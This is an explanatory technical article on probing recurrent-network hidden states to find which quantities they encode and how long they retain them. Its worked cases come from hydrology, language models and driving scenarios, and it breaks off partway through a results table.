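# Probing the Hidden States of Recurrent Networks and Measuring How Long They Remember

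## Recurrent networks, hidden states and probes

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a year of daily rainfall, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector of numbers it computed at the previous step, and passes the result to the next step. Engineers have trained such networks to translate text, recognise speech and handwriting, and predict many other kinds of series.

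Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good enough, but nobody chooses what the numbers in the state represent. To find out, researchers record the states of a trained network and fit a much smaller model, called a probe, that predicts a known quantity from them, such as the speed of a moving object or the moisture of the soil. If the quantity comes from an earlier point in the sequence, the same procedure measures how long the network remembers.

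### The recurrent update

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the update in its general form:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at timestep $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $f$ is a function whose trained weights stay the same at every timestep. In the simple recurrent network that Elman introduced in 1990, $f$ is a single layer:

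$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ weights the input, $U$ weights the previous state, $b$ is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. An output layer then computes the network's output from $h_t$.

Anything a recurrent network uses from the past must pass through its state. Suppose two different sequences leave the network in the same state at step $t$, and the inputs from then on are identical. Then $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$ is the same in both cases, and so are all later states and outputs. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does not have this bottleneck, because its attention mechanism reads the stored vectors of earlier positions.

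The argument holds only if "state" covers everything the network carries forward. A network with stacked layers carries one vector per layer, and a bidirectional network also reads the sequence from the end, so one layer's forward vector is only part of the network's state.

### The LSTM and the GRU

Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is the recurrent design that appears most often in probing studies. It carries two vectors, the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. The documentation page for PyTorch's *LSTM*, part of a widely used software library, gives the standard equations. With the library's paired constants added together, they are:

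$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps each component to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate content for the cell. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell content is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell content passes to the hidden state. The hidden state and the cell state both start at zero unless the user supplies other initial values.

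*A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as the fast part of the state and $c$ as the slow part. The network recomputes $h$ completely at each step, whereas old content in $c$ only shrinks by the factor $f_t$. If a component's forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, it loses half of its content in under seven steps; at 0.99, this takes about 69. The LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants, each different in one respect, in *LSTM* (2015). Across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, the forget gate and the tanh in the last equation mattered most.

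*Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) points out that an LSTM's output gate lets the cell keep information that is irrelevant to the current output but may be relevant later. Where a component of $o_t$ is near zero, the matching component of $h_t$ is near zero too, whatever the cell holds. A probe that reads only $h_t$ can therefore miss information stored in the cell, so its failure is not evidence that the network has forgotten anything. A study of LSTM memory should at least state whether it probed $h_t$ or the cell state, and preferably report results for both.

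The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues proposed as a simpler alternative, has a single state vector, an update gate $z_t$ that sets how much of the old state carries over, and a reset gate $r_t$ that sets how much of it enters the new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b) \\
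h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell and exposes its whole state at every step, as *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) notes. A probe on $h_t$ therefore has access to everything the layer carries forward.

### Probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a function $g$ that maps a model's internal representation of an input to some property $z$ of that input. To probe a recurrent network, the researcher freezes the trained network, runs it over many sequences, and stores the state at each timestep with the true value of the property, which comes from annotation, measurement or a simulator. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the value from the state on some of the sequences and tests it on the others. Splitting the data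 by whole sequences is safer than splitting it by timesteps, because neighbouring states in one sequence are often nearly identical. As Belinkov stresses, the score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network, so an accuracy of, say, 87.8% means little on its own.

A linear probe predicts a weighted sum of the state's components plus a constant:

$$\hat{z}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

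When the quantity is a category, the probe computes one such sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities. A small nonlinear probe puts a layer of its own in between:

$$\hat{z}_t = v \cdot \phi(A h_t + a) + b$$

where $\phi$ is a function such as tanh. The difference matters even in tiny cases. Take a state with two components, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chances, and let the quantity be whether they agree. A linear probe can get at most three of the four possible cases right, while a probe with one hidden layer can get all four.

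In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to read bracketed sums and differences symbol by symbol and predict the result. Two obvious ways to do this are to keep a running total of the whole expression, or to work out each pair of brackets separately and store the intermediate results. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), just after the 3, the running total is 6 and the value inside the current brackets is −1. They fitted linear probes for both numbers at every timestep of their best network. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated with the true running total at 0.95 and with the bracket values at only 0.52. The network seems to carry something close to a running total. However, the match was poor for expressions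 whose brackets nest towards the right, which a symbolic running total would handle easily.

Researchers were probing hidden states before the technique had that name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the work back to Elman, who in 1991 plotted the path of a simple recurrent network's states as it read a sentence. By 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight were classifying the hidden states of a recurrent translation system by their grammatical properties. In the same year Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image networks. They named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it. Hupkes and colleagues built theirs for recurrent networks and called them diagnostic classifiers. Transformers then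 displaced recurrent networks in most language work, until designs such as Mamba and RWKV, both from 2023, matched transformers of equal size with a state that does not grow with the text. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, found that linear probes largely carry over to Mamba, but they probed the vector that passes from layer to layer and left a closer study of the recurrent state to future work.

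### What a probe's score measures

For a quantity on a continuous scale the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always predicting $\bar{z}$, the mean of the data being evaluated. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does only as well as predicting the mean. A least-squares linear probe cannot score below 0 on its own training data, because setting its weights to zero and its constant to the mean would give a score of 0. On held-out data, R² can be negative. For example, if the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 3, 2 and 1, its squared errors sum to 8, those of the mean sum to 2, and R² is −3. Negative scores typically come from a probe with many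 weights and few examples, or from test sequences that differ systematically from the training sequences.

It is tempting to take R² as the amount of information in the state. Written out, the recurrent update makes $h_t$ a fixed function of the initial state and of all inputs so far, provided the network has no random element. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

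$$I(Z; h_t) \le I(Z; h_0, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The state can hold less about $Z$ than its initial value and the inputs did. It can never hold more.

Probes often do far better on processed vectors than on raw inputs. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images, and the probe after the last block misclassified 31%. No layer can add information about the image, but the layers make the information easier for a probe to use. Even untrained layers can do this: in a small digit classifier with random weights, they cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This is why researchers compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network, or on a control task with random labels.

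Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be simple. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear one because a probe should read out what the network has computed, not do the computing itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a probe's score gives only a lower bound, which falls short by the probe's own error, so the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is mathematically correct, but the paper also shows that if every sentence in context gets its own unique vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about a word's grammar as the sentence did. An ideal probe would then reveal nothing about what the network has accomplished. (A recurrent state of fixed size and finite precision must eventually lose information,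 because the possible sequences come to outnumber the possible states.) Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs to define ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense it contains all of the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it, and decryption makes the information usable without creating any. They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

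$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second. If the family consists of linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the difference between the two terms equals R² times the variance of $Y$. The R² of the best linear probe therefore measures the information about $Y$ that a linear predictor can extract from $X$. This R² cannot be negative, because every permitted family includes predictors that ignore $X$. A negative held-out R² therefore shows that the researcher failed to find a good probe, and does not measure how much information the state contains. Similarly, when a linear probe scores low, a different probe might still succeed.

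### Decodable, retained, used

Researchers use probes to test which quantities can be read from the current hidden state $h_t$ and how long an earlier item stays readable. To measure how long, they train a separate probe for each lag $k$ to predict the input or event at step $t-k$ from $h_t$. Plotting the probes' scores against $k$ gives a retention curve.

A probe's good score on a present quantity may or may not depend on the network's memory. The running total in the arithmetic task depends on every number so far, but a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself. When Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, a transformer language model, for part of speech in eleven languages, its contextual vectors beat a control based on the word alone in only five. Scores at longer lags are also ambiguous. Yesterday's soil moisture is easy to guess from today's, so a probe could recover it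 from a state that encodes only today's.

A guest arrives at noon in a damp coat, and the host correctly infers that it was raining at breakfast. In that sense, the breakfast rain is decodable from the coat. If the coat has been damp since breakfast, it has also retained a trace of that rain. If it was dry until five minutes ago, the host can still make the same correct inference, because wet mornings tend to turn into wet middays, but the coat has retained nothing from breakfast. Whether the guest uses the dampness is a separate question. He may borrow an umbrella when he leaves because his coat is wet, or he may never think about it.

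A quantity is decodable from a network's state if a given kind of probe predicts it from the state on new data. It is retained if the state has carried it forward from the earlier step, without help from later inputs that repeat or reveal it. It is used if the network's later outputs depend on it. Belinkov observes that early probing studies tended to assume that decodable quantities were used, and Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Even a high probe score can't show that the network uses a quantity. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the quantity in the state and check whether the later outputs change.

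## Reading physical quantities from the state at one moment

The same rainfall can make a river flood or barely raise it, depending on how wet the soil already is and how much snow lies on the hills. Conventional models of river flow therefore explicitly track the water in soil and snow. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained an LSTM that has no explicit variables for either. Its inputs are 365 days of precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited), together with 21 fixed attributes of the catchment, the area that drains into the river. Its only output is the river's discharge (the flow of water past the gauge) on the last day. A single network covers 669 catchments in Great Britain.

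The network's training data doesn't include soil moisture or snow depth. If a probe can still read these quantities from the state, the network has used the weather and the catchment's attributes to compute something that varies with these quantities.

### Fitting the probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the frozen network's state at every timestep. Lees and colleagues recorded the LSTM's cell state, which has 64 components.
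2. Match each recorded state with the value of the quantity at the same place and time. If the dates slip by one day, the state from before a storm ends up beside the soil moisture from after it.
3. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets by whole trajectories, sites or years. To find out whether a probe works on new rivers, keep whole rivers out of its training data.
4. Standardise the state components and the target: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, taking both from the training data alone.
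5. Fit the probe with several strengths of penalty, and keep the strength that predicts the validation data best.
6. Score the chosen probe on the test data.

In *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) chose their probe's penalty by fitting on the years before 2023 and checking on 2023. They then scored the probe on 2024 and 2025.

A probe needs a penalty because the components of a state are often strongly correlated. Plain least squares can give two nearly identical components large weights of opposite sign, which happen to cancel on the training data and fail to cancel on new data. Ridge regression discourages this by adding the squared weights to the quantity it minimises. With $n$ recorded states $c_i$, target values $y_i$, weights $\beta$ and a constant $b$, it solves

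$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - b - \beta\cdot c_i\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The elastic net adds the absolute values of the weights as well:

$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - b - \beta\cdot c_i\right)^2 + \alpha\rho\sum_j |\beta_j| + \frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

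Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives ridge regression. The squared term spreads weight evenly over correlated components, and the absolute term pushes the weights of uninformative components to exactly zero. Lees and colleagues used the elastic net with $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 0.15$. They chose these values for the best performance on the training sample, while ensuring that uninformative weights went to zero. The training sample is a poor basis for choosing the penalty, because the squared error on it never falls as the penalty increases.

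The absolute term can also set every weight to zero, which matters for one of Lees and colleagues' results below. This happens when no component of the state has a covariance with the target, positive or negative, larger in size than $\alpha\rho$. The probe then predicts the same value everywhere. With their settings the threshold is 0.15, so a component with a standard deviation of 0.2 would need a correlation above 0.75 with a standardised target to move the weights from zero. Standardising the components removes this bias against those that vary little, but Lees and colleagues describe standardising the target and not the cell state.

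Many researchers compare the linear probe with a small nonlinear one. If the nonlinear probe does clearly better on held-out data, the state probably contains information that no weighted sum can extract. Lees and colleagues mention, for example, that an LSTM might store soil moisture in one form when the river is low and in another when it is high. The gap could also arise because the penalty on the linear probe is too strong, or because the nonlinear probe has learned to identify individual sites from their states and output the typical value for each. When the two probes score about the same, a weighted sum captures most of what the nonlinear probe can find.

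### Soil moisture in 669 catchments

Lees and colleagues used soil moisture and snow depth from ERA5-Land as the probes' targets. ERA5-Land is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past conditions by running a physical model of the land surface on recorded weather. The probes therefore show agreement with another model, although a fairly independent one, since ERA5-Land does not take in soil moisture observations directly. The researchers fitted one probe for each of four soil depths, with the same weights in every catchment, and computed the correlation between prediction and target separately for each catchment.

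The table gives the median correlations, their squares, and the results of two control experiments from the appendix. The appendix also lists scores for the original experiment. These differ from the scores in the main text, most of all for the deepest layer, and Lees and colleagues do not explain why.

| Soil depth | Median correlation, main text | Squared | Original, appendix | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
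|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Lees and colleagues suggest that the deepest layer scores lowest because shallower soil has more to do with discharge. This explanation fits the deepest layer better than the surface layer, which scores below the two layers beneath it.

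Lees and colleagues label the soil scores as results from the training period. A probe with 64 weights and a constant is unlikely to overfit years of daily data from 669 catchments, so its scores on new years may not be much lower. They leave testing the probe on catchments outside its training data to future work. They also fitted a probe to a satellite-based soil moisture product and got a median correlation of 0.64. That product and the top layer of ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50, so some of the probes' errors may well be errors in the targets.

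#### Correlation and explained variance

The paper's abstract gives these results as R² above 0.8, but they are correlations. Lees and colleagues also confuse the two measures for snow depth. They report a median correlation of 0.84 and conclude that the probe describes 84% of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of 0.84, or about 71%.

Even 71% is a best case, because a correlation ignores errors of scale and of level. Within one catchment, R² and the correlation $r$ are related by

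$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_p}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_p - m_y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

where $m_p$ and $s_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probe's predictions, and $m_y$ and $s_y$ are those of the true values. The first subtracted term grows when the predictions swing too little or too much. Penalties tend to cause the former, since they shrink the weights. Suppose a single standardised component has a correlation of 0.9 with a standardised target. The elastic net with the settings of Lees and colleagues gives it a weight of about 0.41 where least squares would give 0.9. The correlation of the predictions with the target is still 0.9, but R² drops from 0.81 to 0.57.

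The last term grows when the predictions have the wrong average, which was a real problem for the soil probes. Lees and colleagues plot one catchment whose soil is drier than the British mean. The predictions rise and fall at the right times, but around the British mean. If the error in the average is as large as the standard deviation of the catchment's own soil moisture, R² cannot be above zero, however high the correlation. The 60 catchments with the largest errors of this kind were mostly much wetter or much drier than average.

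#### Why the probe missed the catchment averages

Lees and colleagues attribute this to the probe's single constant, which cannot fit 669 different averages, but that explanation is not quite right. The probe's average prediction in a catchment is $\beta \cdot \bar{c} + b$, where $\bar{c}$ is the catchment's average state, so it can differ between catchments even though $b$ does not. The network receives each catchment's soil texture and climate, so the average states very likely differ. Either no weighted sum of the 64 state components gives the right averages, or the penalty kept the probe from finding one that does.

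When they fitted a separate probe for each catchment, the problem disappeared. They also tried keeping a single probe and giving it one extra input per catchment, equal to 1 for that catchment and 0 for all others. This sharply reduced the errors in level but hardly changed the correlations. The extra inputs make the probe more useful for estimating soil moisture, but the improvement is not evidence about the LSTM, because the inputs supply the catchment's identity from outside and the probe learns each catchment's average from the training targets.

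The nonlinear probe, which had two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, is more informative because it receives only the cell state. Its correlations were similar to those of the linear probe, but its errors in level were much smaller. Lees and colleagues infer that the state contains the catchment averages in a nonlinear form. They may be right, but a flexible probe could also learn the averages, at least roughly, from a state that only identifies the catchment. Testing the probe on catchments left out of its training would help distinguish between these explanations.

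#### The shuffled and shifted controls

In the first control, Lees and colleagues paired the states from one catchment with the soil moisture of another and refitted the probes. The correlations fell only to between 0.68 and 0.76. Britain is small enough for much of it to get wet and dry out together, and some neighbouring catchments share an ERA5-Land grid cell. Judging by the squared correlations, the wrong catchment's state accounts for roughly half of the variance in soil moisture. The right catchment's state accounts for about another quarter, and only this additional quarter is evidence that the state reflects its own catchment.

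They then shifted the states by 180 days relative to the target, which lowered the scores more. The second layer fell from 0.90 to 0.26, though the third still reached 0.63. A probe fitted on shifted data can reverse the sign of its weights and predict dry summer soil from a wet winter state, so the yearly cycle probably accounts for much of the remaining score.

Both controls support the claim that the state tracks the soil at a particular place and time. They do not show that the LSTM had to learn this, because neither compares the trained network with an untrained one or with a regression on recent rainfall.

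#### The snow probe that found nothing

When Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight was zero. They then fitted it to the same LSTM using only the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow, and the median correlation was 0.84. Snow is almost absent from the other 636 catchments, so a component that tracks it well in the 33 can easily have a covariance below 0.15 across all the data, and the elastic net then discards it. From the first fit alone, a researcher might have concluded that the LSTM held no information about snow.

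The 0.84 correlation for snow also needs some caution. Lees and colleagues describe the years 1998 to 2008 as the test period in one place and as training data in another, so it is unclear whether the probe was trained on those years. The series also cover whole years, so easy predictions, such as no snow in July, raise the correlation. The appendix reports shuffled and shifted scores for the four soil layers but not for snow, where the shift would have been especially useful for checking the effect of the seasons.

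### One cell or many

Earlier work looked for a single cell that behaves like a store of water. In 2018, Kratzert and co-authors found, by visual inspection, individual LSTM cells that track the amount of water held as snow. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) made the comparison more systematic in *NeuralHydrology*. They trained a ten-unit LSTM for each of two American river basins, one with heavy snow and one with none, and correlated each cell with three stores in an established hydrological model: snow, water in the upper soil, and groundwater.

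In both basins, several cells correlated strongly with the two soil stores, and in the snowy basin some also correlated strongly with the snow. Kratzert and colleagues picked the cell that matched the snow best and traced which inputs had changed its value in one example. Precipitation raised the value and sunshine lowered it, and both mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing, as one would expect of a snow store. The groundwater match was closer in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the river (44% of the flow, against 66% in the other), which they could not explain.

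A high correlation for the best of ten cells is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything with a yearly cycle will correlate to some degree with snow or groundwater. A search through single cells can also miss information that the state contains. Suppose one cell holds soil moisture plus temperature, another holds temperature alone, and the two quantities are independent with equal variance. The first cell has a correlation of 0.71 with soil moisture and the second has none, yet subtracting the second from the first recovers soil moisture exactly. Training does not force an LSTM to keep each quantity in its own cell, so Lees and colleagues probed all 64 components together.

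Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, simulated 200 years of weather and river flow, so they could compare an LSTM's hidden state with the exact values of the soil water and snow that produced the flow. They trained the LSTM on 120 of those years and tested it on the other 80. Some of the hidden state's 28 components resembled soil water or snow, but not very closely, and the component most like snow faded much more gradually than the snow itself. In a second design, separate LSTMs first estimated soil water and snow, then passed the estimates to the network that predicts the flow. This cut the typical error on test data from 0.72 to 0.50. The plain LSTM had apparently not learned everything useful about soil water and snow, although the second design also had the advantage of training on their true values.

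A piece of metal bent past its elastic limit stays deformed, so the stress in it depends on its history. Engineers' equations summarise this history in internal variables such as the accumulated plastic strain, a running total of permanent deformation that grows while the metal yields and stays constant while it behaves elastically. Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction*, trained an LSTM to predict the average stress in a plate with a hole from the sequence of strains imposed on it, and plotted the 64 units of its hidden state over time. Some units stayed active throughout, and others reacted briefly when the direction of loading changed. Most of the units did not behave like classical internal variables.

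Guevara Garban and colleagues also found that two directions in the 64-dimensional space account for about 88% of the variance of the hidden states, and they relate this low-dimensional structure to the variables in the engineers' equations. The link is loose because they averaged the states over all test simulations before plotting them, which hides the differences between loading histories. A steady movement along the main direction could therefore reflect either accumulating deformation or the passage of time. They did not fit a probe to check whether a weighted sum of the 64 units follows the plastic strain, even if no single unit does. This would be easy to do because the equations give the true plastic strain at every step.

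### A probe that stops working when the network runs on its own

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues compares a designated component with a fitted probe on the same network. They built LandWM, a world model, which predicts how the state of a system responds to an action. Here the system is the land surface of the southern Great Plains of the United States, and the action is rain. For each 9 km grid cell, the model keeps a state of 101 numbers and updates it every six hours. Five of the numbers are amounts of stored water, and the other 96 are free channels with no assigned meaning. The model learns to predict satellite measurements and is never given a soil moisture value. The surface store gets its meaning from physical equations that connect the stored water to what the satellites measure.

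Li and colleagues compared the surface store with readings from sensors buried at 28 weather stations. The median correlation in 2024 was 0.82 without any fitting, and a ridge probe on all 101 numbers in the state did no better. When they replaced the physical equations with neural networks, the model predicted the satellite measurements just as well, but the correlation between its surface store and the sensors fell to 0.32. A ridge probe still reached 0.81, so the soil moisture was still in the state, but no longer in the component named for it.

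Li and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, with no world model, to the recent rain, temperature and sunlight at the stations, using one set of weights for all of them. It scored 0.78, close to the probes' scores of around 0.8, so most of what the probes read could come from a fairly simple summary of past weather. To find a difference, they looked at 36 storms that the satellite rainfall data had missed. LandWM uses the same rainfall data but also takes in the satellites' measurements of the ground. The change in its surface store was closer than the regression's prediction to the change at the sensors in 26 to 28 of the 36 storms, depending on the training run. The improvement was small, though. Soil moisture at the sensors typically rose by 0.052 as a fraction of soil volume, compared with 0.009 in the model.

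A state can also match the sensors well in ordinary weather and still respond wrongly to rain. In another version, Li and colleagues replaced the model's water balance with a GRU and kept the physical equations for the satellites. Its surface store had a correlation of 0.81 with the sensors. When they added a storm of 20 to 50 mm to a single grid cell, the soil moisture there rose by only 0.002, while natural storms of that size raise it by about 0.108 at the sensors. When they added the same storm to the whole region, soil moisture rose by 0.112. Real storms cover large areas, so the network could learn that regional rain wets the soil without learning that local rain does. The original LandWM responded well to the local storm but far too weakly to the regional one.

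Li and colleagues fitted all their probes on filtering states, which the model computes while satellite data keep correcting it. They then applied the same weights to rollouts, in which the model runs for ten days on rain and weather alone. The probe's median correlation in 2024 fell from 0.82 to 0.77 for LandWM. It fell from 0.81 to 0.59 for the version with neural networks in place of the satellite equations, with a standard deviation of 0.27 over two training runs, so the probe transferred well in one run, at around 0.8, and badly in the other, at 0.3 to 0.4. A third version, with neural networks in place of both the satellite equations and the water balance, still scored 0.78 in its single run, so the lack of physical equations cannot be the whole cause of the drop.

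Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the state drifting away from the states on which they fitted the probe. If they are right, the lower score does not measure how much the model has forgotten, because the state may still encode soil moisture in a form that the old probe's weights no longer fit. They could test this by fitting a new probe on rollout states. If the score recovered, the state had retained the information.

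## Following a quantity through time

Researchers can follow a quantity through time in three ways, which differ in the timesteps they use to train a probe and to test it. One way is to fit a new probe on later states, as Li and colleagues could do for their rollouts.

### Refitting, lag decoding and transfer

The simplest design follows one early quantity, such as the position of a car at the start of a manoeuvre. The researcher trains a new probe for it at each later timestep:

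$$\hat{z}_s = w_t \cdot h_t + b_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the quantity at step $s$, and the researcher fits $w_t$ and $b_t$ only to states from step $t$. This design, called refitting, gives each timestep its own weights, so the probe still finds the information if the network moves it to other components.

Lag decoding, the design with a separate probe or decoder $g_k$ for each lag $k$, moves the target along with the state and uses states from all timesteps:

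$$\hat{x}_{t-k} = g_k(h_t)$$

This suits a stream such as text, which has no single event worth following. It also gives far more training data, since one sequence of 1,000 characters contains 990 examples at lag 10. However, the scores average over positions, so they will hardly show it if a network keeps the first word of every sentence and drops the rest.

To test transfer, the researcher trains a probe at one timestep and applies it at others with its weights unchanged. Repeating this for every pair of timesteps gives a square table of scores, which neuroscientists call a temporal generalization matrix.

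A small example shows why transfer is useful alongside refitting. Suppose a state has two components, and the network rotates it by 90 degrees at every step. A value $z$ with mean zero starts in the first component. It moves to the second after one step, returns to the first with its sign reversed after two, and is back where it began after four. A refitted linear probe has an R² of 1 at every step. The probe trained at the start reads only the first component, so its R² over these five states is 1, 0, −3, 0 and 1. No information has been lost, and only comparing the two sets of scores shows that its form has changed. If the refitted probe also scored near zero, the information would be gone, or at least a linear probe could not read it.

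Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested how well probes transferred between timesteps in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. An English verb agrees in number with its subject, so to continue "the key to the cabinets" with "is", the network must use the number of "key", not "cabinets". Each test sentence had five words between subject and verb, the third of which was a noun of the opposite number to the subject. In sentences where the model assigned the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, probes trained and tested at the same timestep usually did well. Probes trained at any of the five steps between subject and verb also worked at the other four, but those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network apparently kept the subject's number but changed its encoding just after the subject.

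Refitting alone would have been ambiguous because the intervening noun always has the opposite number to the subject. A probe trained on hidden states after the noun could score well by reading the noun's number and reversing it. Probes trained on states before the noun could not have learned to do this, and they still worked after it.

In sentences where the model preferred the wrong verb, the probe's accuracy fell below chance at the two steps after the intervening noun. With two categories, accuracy below chance means the probe is still picking something up, probably the number of the intervening noun. Giulianelli and colleagues instead conclude that the states no longer contain any information about number.

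Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found a clearer case in the same model. They trained a linear probe to identify the subject's grammatical number at the subject itself, then tested it at later words in sentences whose two nouns differ in number. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one category above a randomly chosen example of the other, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. For two individual units, the AUC stayed high throughout. For all the other units together, it was fairly high up to the word before the second noun, then dropped to about zero. An AUC of zero means the ranking is perfectly reversed, so these units now held the number of the latest noun, which a researcher would miss by treating every low score as forgetting.

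### Half-life and retained fraction

Two numbers are useful for summarising a retention curve. Let $S(k)$ be the score at lag $k$, let $k_0$ be the shortest lag measured, and let $S_{\text{floor}}$ be the score of a probe that ignores the state. For R² the floor is 0. For accuracy it is the share of the most common category. The retained fraction is

$$F(k) = \frac{S(k) - S_{\text{floor}}}{S(k_0) - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

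and the half-life is the number of steps after $k_0$ until $F$ first falls to one half. (For inputs, the sum of R² over all lags gives the memory capacity.)

This half-life, unlike that of a radioactive element, usually depends on the step from which it is measured. A network might hold a quantity almost perfectly for 50 steps and then lose it within five. The half-life measured from step 40 would then be much shorter than the one measured from step 1. The half-life also depends on the score. If the correlation between prediction and truth falls exponentially, and R² is its square, the half-life in R² is exactly half the half-life in correlation. The term "retained fraction" is also slightly misleading, because a score can stay high when later inputs reveal the quantity again.

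### A GRU trained on driving manoeuvres

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) probes several models that generate motorway manoeuvres for testing driver-assistance systems, including a GRU with 32 hidden units. Each manoeuvre, such as a car cutting in front of the recording vehicle, has 100 timesteps. At each step the network receives the time, the car's lateral position and its speed. Mammen and colleagues compute twelve quantities from each complete manoeuvre and probe for them in the states at steps 10, 50 and 99.

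The table shows R² for half of these quantities. The last column comes from a baseline that uses principal components of the complete manoeuvre instead of the GRU's state.

| Quantity | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 99 | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial lateral position | 0.982 | 0.571 | 0.131 | 0.996 |
| Starting speed | 0.984 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 1.000 |
| Acceleration during the lane change | 0.246 | 0.401 | 0.016 | 0.400 |
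| Final lateral position | 0.475 | 0.779 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Final speed | 0.793 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Speed change | 0.699 | 0.924 | 0.948 | 1.000 |

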